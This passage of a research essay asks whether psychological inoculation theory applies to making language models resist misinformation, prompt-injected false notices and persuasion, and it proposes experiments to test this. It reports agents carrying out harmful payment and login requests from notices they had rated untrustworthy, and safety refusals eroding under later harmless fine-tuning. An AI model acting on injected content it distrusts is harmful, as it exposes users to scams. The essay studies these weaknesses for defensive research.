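In a separate experiment, Kanaan and colleagues asked three models only for ratings, of genuine information and of generated stories that were supposed to mislead. An example of their warnings here is "False polling claims can spread rapidly by mimicking official communications", which contains no instruction and so is closer to a forewarning in the psychologist's sense. The table gives the chance that a model rated a random genuine item above a random generated one, where 50% is guessing, and how far the message shifted the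 model towards scepticism of all items, in standard deviations:

| Model | No message | Warning | Unrelated text | Shift from warning | Shift from unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 71.3% | 67.1% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.6% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The warning improved discrimination slightly, though on GPT-OSS the gain was within the margin of error. But text unrelated to deception made all three models at least as sceptical as the warning did. A model that becomes more suspicious after a warning may therefore be reacting to the extra text rather than to the danger the warning describes. Most of the generated stories that the researchers checked were true or unverifiable, so the percentages measure how well models separate two kinds of text. This is easier to interpret than a failure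 to spot lies, but less useful.

### Distrusting a notice and acting on it

Threat is supposed to make people resist the persuasion they recognise, but in these models recognition and resistance are only weakly connected. With no defence, Gemini carried out 27% of the harmful requests based on notices it had rated 3 or lower out of 7, and the other four models carried out 63–99%. Gemini refused every request for a payment or login details but obeyed 48% of the logistics notices, even though it rated them 1.7 on average.

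Kanaan and colleagues also found the gap with 204 real attacks, which they adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages. The four open models acted on 65–99% of the attacks they distrusted. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar gap in a wider range of tasks. Agents that could identify the risk in an action still tended to take it when placed in the same situation, and passed only 13.3% of the tests of their behavior.

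The user's request explains part of this. In another version of the test, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. Adding spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam lowered the average rating by nearly a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. Developers train models to do what users ask, and a direct request can apparently outweigh a model's low rating of the notice. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that after training to follow instructions, three of four open models became most susceptible to misinformation when it came from the user.

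Acting on a logistics notice can be reasonable, because a model can't verify whether a fictional office has moved, and a user who wants to go there may have reasons to believe the notice. This reasoning doesn't apply to a payment that the model has just rated as untrustworthy.

Asking the rating question was also a defence. When the researchers left it out, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, about as much as the forewarning had reduced them. Llama's rate rose from 75% to 98%. Reminding a model of the rating it had given lowered harmful actions by 16 points on average. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 56% with the reminder, compared with 79% with the forewarning. The reminder added no new information, because the rating was already in the conversation.

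These effects fit an explanation based on attention better than one based on threat. A question about credibility contains no warning that an attack is coming or that the model is vulnerable to one. It makes the model produce a judgement just before it acts, and that judgement then has some influence on the action. The question might still be a mild forewarning, since people rarely ask how credible a message is unless they have doubts. Asking the model to rate something irrelevant, such as how formal the notice is, would help separate these explanations.

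### Warnings combined with analysis

If a warning alone mostly makes models reluctant, it might do more when the model also analyses the message. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help models identify disinformation in articles and social media posts. The model first explains whether the text has each of five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. It then receives its own analysis, along with a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and decides whether the text is disinformation.

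The researchers present the warning as threat and the analysis as the refutational part of inoculation. Across five models and five English datasets, their method raised the average F1 score from 0.716 to 0.778. But every test included both parts, so we can't tell from the study which one helped. The analysis also isn't a refutation in McGuire's sense, because it describes what the author wants and doesn't have to identify what is wrong with the argument.

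A higher F1 score also does not necessarily mean that a model is better at telling disinformation from honest articles. F1 combines the share of disinformation that the model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a model is given 40 false articles and 60 honest ones, and flags 24 of the false and 5 of the honest. Its F1 is 0.70. If it flags articles more readily, and so flags 34 of the false and 16 of the honest, F1 rises to 0.76, although *d′*, which measures how well it separates the two kinds, stays at about 1.6.

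The study splits its results by whether the model identified the intent correctly, which might have shown whether the content of the analysis mattered. For the aim of undermining public institutions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.905 when it was right about the intent and 0.796 when it was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher when it was wrong (0.941) than when it was right (0.836). Articles with an obvious aim may also be easier to classify, so even a consistent pattern would have been hard to interpret.

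Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, separated the parts of their message more carefully. They described the persuasion strategies most common in 214,646 fact-checked claims, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear, and which ones tend to appear together. A separate reminder said that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. GPT-4o mini, answering as simulated American adults, then rated 40 true claims and 240 AI-generated false ones about events after its training data ended. The table shows how much more believable it found the true claims, on a 7-point scale:

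| Message | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Prompt to think about accuracy | 0.77 |
| Reminder only | 1.00 |
| Strategies only | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder | 2.06 |

With both parts, the model believed true claims more than before and false ones less, which general suspicion can't explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash reacted differently. For claims it reported having no factual knowledge of, learning the strategies alone halved the gap between its belief in true and false claims, from 0.88 to 0.44, because it believed the true ones less but not the false ones. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96.

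Information about manipulation was therefore harmful for Gemini until the message also stated what that information didn't prove. The forewarning in Kanaan and colleagues' study had no such limit, which may be one reason it kept so many legitimate tasks from being completed. In Guo and colleagues' study, models that learned the strategies also had to name the ones they detected before rating each claim, so some of the gain could come from that extra step. The true claims also came from news outlets and official sources, while GPT-4o wrote the false ones, so differences in style could have helped the models.

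The researchers gave the same messages to 749 American adults. The full message widened GPT-4o mini's gap by 1.29 points but the adults' gap by only 0.23, which was not statistically significant. The adults did benefit on claims about unfamiliar subjects, where their gap grew by 0.42 points.

### Training models to refuse false notices

Kanaan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. For a genuine notice, the target was the action the user had requested. For every false notice, it was to take no action and give the same sentence, which said that the message showed signs of being false or a scam and should be verified. Control models trained only on genuine notices, for the same number of steps. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on the 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests:

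| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained to refuse | Genuine tasks done after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 99.0% |

When the model rated the notice first, refusal training cut harmful actions by 70 percentage points on Llama and 83 on Gemma compared with the controls. The reductions were smaller compared with the untrained models (50 and 71 points) because training on genuine notices alone had made the controls more likely to act. Against either baseline, refusal training reduced harmful actions far more than putting the forewarning or the refuted examples in the prompt did. Llama's combination of 27.3% and 96.6% is also a much better trade-off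 than forewarning achieved, although the attacks were different.

The protection was weaker without the rating question, and for Llama it was unreliable. Llama's three training runs differed so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the control ran from a reduction of 62 points to an increase of 8. The training examples had never included a rating question, so the models can't have learned to refuse only when they saw one. The question seems to have strengthened the refusals they had learned. It also made Gemma decline more genuine requests.

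Adding a message with refuted examples to the trained models' prompts had a similar effect. Harmful actions fell further, to 12.9% on Llama and 7.4% on Gemma, but the models completed only 76.0% and 71.6% of genuine requests. The researchers advise against combining the message with the training.

This experiment compares training with prompting, and neither kind of training target contained refutations, so it can't show whether refutations make better targets than refusals. It also doesn't test a warning in the training examples. An engineer could test both by training four copies of a model, one for each combination of prompts (with or without a warning) and targets (refusals or refutations), and then testing every copy with and without the warning. If the warning made the training work better even when the test contained no warning, it would be hard to explain the improvement as obedience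 to the warning.

### Warnings inside the text a model learns to write

A warning can fail when the model trains on the misleading text itself. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. A model trained on the flagged documents still expected Sheeran to beat an amateur runner "by a massive margin", according to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the study. Repeating the warnings many times didn't prevent this. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, helped more, but the models still expressed the false beliefs 39.9% of the time on average.

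Slocum and colleagues had seen a similar result when they labelled their invented documents as synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. The label weakened the beliefs the model formed from the documents only when the claims were the most outlandish. Yet when they showed a model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily spotted the label and recognised the document as false.

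This can happen because the loss rewards the model for predicting the words of the false claim whether or not a warning comes before them. Nothing in the loss requires the model to apply the warning to what follows. A person who reads "the next paragraph is false" can read the paragraph with that in mind from the first word. This difference is another reason to leave the attack out of the loss when training on passages like McGuire's, even if a warning comes first.

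## Whether the human analogy predicts anything new

The analogy between people and models predicts something new only if it implies a result that ordinary learning theory doesn't. That theory already predicts that a fine-tuned model will improve on inputs that resemble its training examples, change most where its loss was high, and lose what it learned when later training moves its weights elsewhere.

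The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates with billiard balls and gas molecules. Shared properties, such as having mass, form the positive analogy. Known differences, such as colour, form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy contains the properties that nobody has yet placed on either side, and new hypotheses come from there. Students and language models could be compared like this:

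| Part of the analogy | Students and language models |
|---|---|
| Positive | Both can give up a correct answer after an argument, and some kinds of prior exposure make both more resistant |
| Negative | A student goes on thinking and forgetting after the session, while a saved model's weights stay the same |
| Neutral | Whether warnings improve training, and whether self-written refutations last longer |

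The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes further conditions that Hesse set. The property carried over must be causally connected to the shared ones, and the two things compared must not be known to differ in anything essential. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. By Hesse's standard, that analogy became unacceptable when they found that the total amount of heat can change, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

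According to an objection in the encyclopedia entry, what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A model's inability to think between conversations matters for a prediction about the week after treatment, but not for one about an immediate attack. Each prediction therefore has to be assessed separately.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an analogy is evidence. Hesse thought that some analogies could make a hypothesis more probable. Paul Bartha replies that the analogy is already part of what we know, so it can only show that a hypothesis deserves a test. The result of the test can then change the odds between the two accounts:

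$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid O)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(O)}$$

The two claims being compared are that the human theory holds for models and that ordinary learning theory is enough. If training on refutations is 90% likely to reduce persuasion under both claims, seeing that reduction does not change the odds between them. If a result is 60% likely under the human theory and 15% likely under ordinary learning theory, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the human theory by four.

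### The case for immunising models

The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 that language models need immunisation against misinformation. They were commenting on a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that models were especially likely to accept claims written in authoritative clinical prose, such as a false recommendation inserted into a real discharge note.

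Van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend inoculation prompting, in which an engineer would fine-tune a model on false health claims under a system prompt instructing it to produce misinformation. They expect the model to learn "what health misinformation is" and to be more truthful when later prompted to be helpful.

Inoculation prompting has little in common with McGuire's procedure, and ordinary learning theory provides the reason to expect a benefit from it. It also carries a risk, since Mayne and colleagues' models absorbed false claims from documents that labelled them as false. An instruction might separate the falsehoods better than a label does, but this needs to be tested on health claims.

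The Mount Sinai study raises another problem for the human analogy. The researchers presented each claim in a neutral form and with ten logical fallacies, and most of the fallacies made models less likely to accept the claim. Prebunking teaches people to spot such fallacies. Training a model to do the same would target attacks it already resists relatively well, and the plain clinical note would remain a problem.

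Raza and colleagues argue more broadly that training a model on human preferences gives it a weak signal about any particular falsehood, because developers reward truthfulness along with helpfulness and other qualities. They say that training on false claims paired with corrections teaches the model directly what to reject.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still call the method data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered or extra examples to a training set so that a model handles more cases. Raza and colleagues use standard supervised fine-tuning, and their "dose" is a mixing ratio. Removing the word "vaccine" from their description would not change the code, the data or the resulting model.

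The sceptic is right about the procedure, but the human research could still be useful if it led engineers to choose better training data than they would have chosen without it.

### Refutation, transfer and unchallenged beliefs

In people, refuting attacks on a truism protects it better than adding reasons for it. Ordinary learning theory predicts the same result for the simplest version of the experiment on language models, because the model trained on refutations was trained on inputs more like the test. The refutation examples contain an argument against brushing teeth, as the test does, whereas the supportive examples contain only a question and reasons to brush.

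Earlier results from training without attacks fit this explanation. Xhonneux and colleagues found that such training added no protection, and Kanaan and colleagues found that models trained only on genuine notices became more likely to act on false ones. But neither study used arguments supporting a disputed belief, so neither is a true supportive control.

A test that separates the accounts would have to include the enamel argument in both groups of training prompts. One model would learn to refute it by explaining the role of saliva. The other, the supportive model, would learn to reply that brushing removes plaque, without mentioning enamel. Ordinary learning theory gives no clear reason for the supportive model to resist less, because it too has practised giving the right answer after an attack. McGuire's theory still predicts that the refuting model will resist more, at least when the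 same attack is repeated, because the refutation discredits the argument.

Protection against arguments that nobody refuted is also weak evidence for the human theory, because most learning methods generalise to some degree. Both accounts predict the partial transfer between subjects that Raza and colleagues found. Testing which changes to the attack remove the protection would provide better evidence.

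In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained a small Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice questions the same way with and without a cue such as "I believe the answer is B", which names an option without giving evidence for it. All four training methods reduced the effect of the trained cue, but the protection transferred less well to five other kinds of cue, including a planted earlier answer and a distracting argument.

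The benefit also depended on the cue's position. In training, the cue always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused, on both models. This dependence isn't inevitable, since one method on Llama was much less sensitive to position. Still, a student who had learned why an argument fails should also reject it when it appears a few lines later, so the result looks more like a learned response to a familiar format.

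The models didn't learn to tell correct cues from wrong ones, either. Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even though about a fifth of the training cues had been correct. Ignoring every cue satisfies the training objective perfectly. But a bare cue contains no argument to refute, so the study can't show how refutations would transfer.

McGuire's theory more distinctively predicts that people's protection against new arguments grows in the days after inoculation, as they look for more support for their beliefs. If a saved model's resistance to new arguments grew without further training, extra text or access to stored notes, ordinary learning theory could not explain it. There is little reason to expect this, because a saved model does not search for support between uses, and the same weights and prompt give the same probabilities a week later.

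The prediction that unchallenged beliefs gain most from inoculation assumes that those beliefs are poorly defended at first. McGuire's students did defend truisms badly, but current models rarely give up easily checked facts, so refutations can do little to improve those answers.

Models have more room to improve on less familiar claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports an audit in which even a single published fact-check could move a model from hedging about a fabrication to rejecting it. The human theory predicts that a first refutation would help, but so does the view that models learn facts from text.

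Researchers could test the two accounts by comparing facts that a model defends equally well, some often disputed in its training text and others never disputed there. Ordinary learning theory predicts similar gains for both groups, because the same kind of refutation should produce similar updates when the starting probabilities are similar. McGuire's account predicts larger gains for the undisputed facts. To find suitable pairs of facts, researchers would need a model whose training text is public.

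### Whether training needs a threat

Inoculation theory predicts that warnings in the training prompts will strengthen a defence. Ordinary learning theory predicts that the warnings will not help and may even weaken the defence, because a warned model has less to learn from each attack.

The difference should show up in tests without a warning. A loss in those tests would count only moderately against the human theory, because the evidence that threat protects people is weak.

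### Refutations that a model writes itself

If McGuire was right that the effort of writing a refutation leaves students looking for more material, the protection from self-written refutations should also last longer. This prediction extends his explanation, and his experiment didn't establish it.

For a model, authorship alone teaches nothing. Suppose it writes replies to a prompt by sampling from its own probabilities, then trains on every reply with the same prompt. The average push on its weights is zero:

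$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When a model is trained on its own replies, each reply's probability is raised in turn, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the changes cancel on average. The model learns only if somebody selects the better replies, or if it wrote them under different conditions, such as before seeing the attack.

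Training a model on a selection of its own refutations requires only a limited change. If the model writes an acceptable refutation with probability *q*, keeping only the acceptable ones gives a new distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one is −log *q*. That is about 0.7 when half the replies are acceptable and 4.6 when one in a hundred is. Text by another author can diverge much more, because it may contain words and phrasing that the model would almost never produce. Ordinary learning theory therefore gives a reason, unrelated to effort, to expect self-written refutations to require smaller changes and interfere less with the model's other behavior.

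The best evidence comes from safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed refusal with replies that explained why each request was harmful. An instruction-tuned model wrote the explanations used to train a related model without that tuning, so they were close to the trained model's own style but not strictly self-written.

Models learned to repeat the fixed refusal within about 100 training steps, as quickly as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence. On one batch of harmful prompts, the gradient at the model's output layer had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for the specific replies. A large initial gradient evidently does not guarantee lasting protection.

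The researchers then trained the models further on harmless data. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received harmful replies:

| Model and safety reply | After safety training | After further training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fixed refusal | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, specific reply | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B, fixed refusal | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 |
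| Mistral 7B, specific reply | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that specific, natural replies improve retention. The models trained on them finished safer in every comparison, but they also started safer. On Qwen they lost slightly more safety than the models trained on fixed refusals, and on Mistral the losses were similar. A third comparison favoured specific replies, with a rise of 25.5 points compared with 38.0 for fixed refusals. The evidence that specific replies leave models safer at the end is therefore stronger than the evidence that they slow the loss of safety.

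Zhang and colleagues measure naturalness by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a model. Lower perplexity generally went with better retention. They also warn that model-generated replies aren't necessarily natural, since models produce stock refusals too. Llama 3 8B, for example, began half its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot provide information".

An engineer could test whether authorship matters by training one copy of a model on refutations the model wrote and another copy on refutations by a different model, matched for perplexity, length and accuracy. Ordinary learning theory predicts that resistance to persuasion would last about equally long in both copies. If it lasted longer in the copy trained on the model's own refutations, McGuire's idea about effort would be a possible explanation.

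### Fading and boosters

Maertens and colleagues argue that lasting protection in people depends on memory. A model's weights don't decay, so a model can lose a trained defence only if it is trained further or something in the prompt overrides the defence.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that further training on 100 harmless examples was enough to badly disrupt refusals, while general ability declined only mildly. A few safety examples then restored the refusals, much as a booster would.

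Guo and colleagues explain both results by where the damage occurs. They measured how sensitive the model's output was to small changes in different weights, and found that harmless training altered a narrow pathway near the output. The model kept its internal representations of harm but lost the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A few examples could restore that connection. Methods that limited this change protected the model at first, but became less effective as fine-tuning grew longer.

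This offers a way to tell whether resistance fades through forgetting or for another reason. If memory works in models as Maertens and colleagues suppose it does in people, a model should lose its resistance as it forgets the refutation. An engineer could ask the model to explain what is wrong with the enamel argument before and after further training. If it still gave the explanation about saliva but now conceded to users who raised the argument, forgetting couldn't be the cause. Guo and colleagues' results suggest this could happen, though they studied refusals, not persuasion.

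Gupta and colleagues studied something closer to persuasion. After further harmless fine-tuning, their models began following cues again, but cue following also rose in a model that had never had the defence. Part of the defence's apparent fading may therefore be a general effect of the later training. Any study of fading needs a copy of the model that goes through the same later training without having had the defence.

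Some of the old weakness also remained immediately after training, which had reduced the influence of cues without removing the route by which they acted. Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) that carry cues to the answer. Resetting those heads to their values without the cue corrected 60–91% of the errors that remained after training, compared with at most 12% for random heads.

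How quickly a model loses its defence depends on how it learned it. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a model that had practised safety reflections since pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, gave almost no harmful replies after harmless fine-tuning. It still gave few after training on harmful examples, which raised the harmful-reply rates of two comparison models above 75%. But each test prompt ended with a marker that started a reflection. The model had kept the ability to reflect when prompted, but the result doesn't show that it would reflect without the marker.

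Long conversations could weaken a defence without any change to the weights. Tests with many turns, such as *Jagged Judges*, usually apply pressure throughout, so their results can't separate a defence fading over time from the cumulative effect of the attacks. A fairer test would put fifty turns of unrelated conversation before a single attack and compare the result with the same attack on the first turn. Kanaan and colleagues measured only immediate effects and left persistence over longer interactions to later work.

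In human studies, a "booster" usually means a reminder of something people have begun to forget. Raza and colleagues mostly use the word for an update covering newly circulating falsehoods, which a model would need even if it remembered every earlier correction. They leave the timing and effect of such updates to future research.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

One experiment could test several of these predictions together. It would train eight groups of copies of the same model, one for each combination of weak or strong attacks, refusals or refutations as the target, and a warning or no warning above each training prompt. A ninth group would get the weak attacks without a warning and learn to respond with supporting reasons that don't address them.

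The engineer could sort attacks by how often they persuade the untrained model, then balance the weak and strong sets for subject and length. Every group should get the same number of prompt tokens and train on the same number of reply tokens, with neutral text added to fill any gap. The refusals should be worded in many ways, because Kim and Kim found that a fixed opening can by itself cause needless refusals.

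The experiment would test each model on the refuted arguments, new arguments on the same subjects, and repaired arguments that deserve agreement. It would repeat the tests after training each model further on harmless data, and compare the results with those of a copy that had received only the harmless training. None of the test prompts would contain a warning. The correct answer should be "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, because a bias toward one answer can look like resistance. For example, one of Gupta and colleagues' methods made Gemma answer D on 54% of questions without a cue, which made it look resistant to cues naming any other letter.

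Suppose that persuasion succeeds 30% of the time in one group and 20% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of test items needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 293$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.3, $p_2$ is 0.2 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.25. The formula treats the two groups' items as separate samples. Giving both groups the same items could reduce the number.

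But with 293 items, an engineer can draw conclusions only about the two particular models she tested. Training the same model again can produce a noticeably different result, as Kanaan and colleagues found with Llama.

If the true persuasion rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the difference between two groups with *k* runs each is roughly:

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

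Adding test items shrinks only the second term. If τ is 8 percentage points, a single run per group leaves an error of at least 11 points, larger than the difference the engineer wants to detect. With 16 runs per group and 1,000 items, the error falls to about 3.4 points, just small enough for 80% power.

The design limits the number of runs needed. Half of the eight groups include a warning, so four runs per group give 16 runs on each side of that comparison. The comparisons of attack strength and target also have 16 runs per side. The supportive group has only one exact counterpart, the group trained on refutations of weak attacks without a warning, so those two groups would need 16 runs each, bringing the total for the experiment to 60.

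Some of the possible results would favour one account over the other:

| Comparison | Favours the human theory | Favours ordinary learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strength | Weak attacks protect better against new arguments | Strong attacks protect as well or better |
| Warning during training | Better resistance in tests without a warning | No gain, or a loss |
| Refutation or support | Refutations protect better when both groups saw the attack | Both protect about equally |
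| Further training | Resistance falls as the model forgets the refutations | Resistance falls although the model can still give them |

If training a model on refutations worked better than training it on refusals, the result would matter to engineers, especially if the model also accepted the repaired arguments. But it wouldn't show which account is right, because a more informative target can teach a model more under either one.

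If training on weak attacks worked better, that result would also need careful interpretation, because very strong attacks might train a model to ignore evidence. The work on friendly adversarial training suggests this, and ordinary learning theory can explain it without the human analogy. Testing the model on the repaired arguments would help detect the problem, since a model that had learned to ignore evidence would reject them too.

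The human theory would get its strongest support if the group given weak attacks, refutations and warnings resisted new arguments best, and by more than the sum of their separate effects. Inoculation theorists expect threat and refutation to reinforce each other. Ordinary learning theory allows such an interaction but gives no reason to expect this one.
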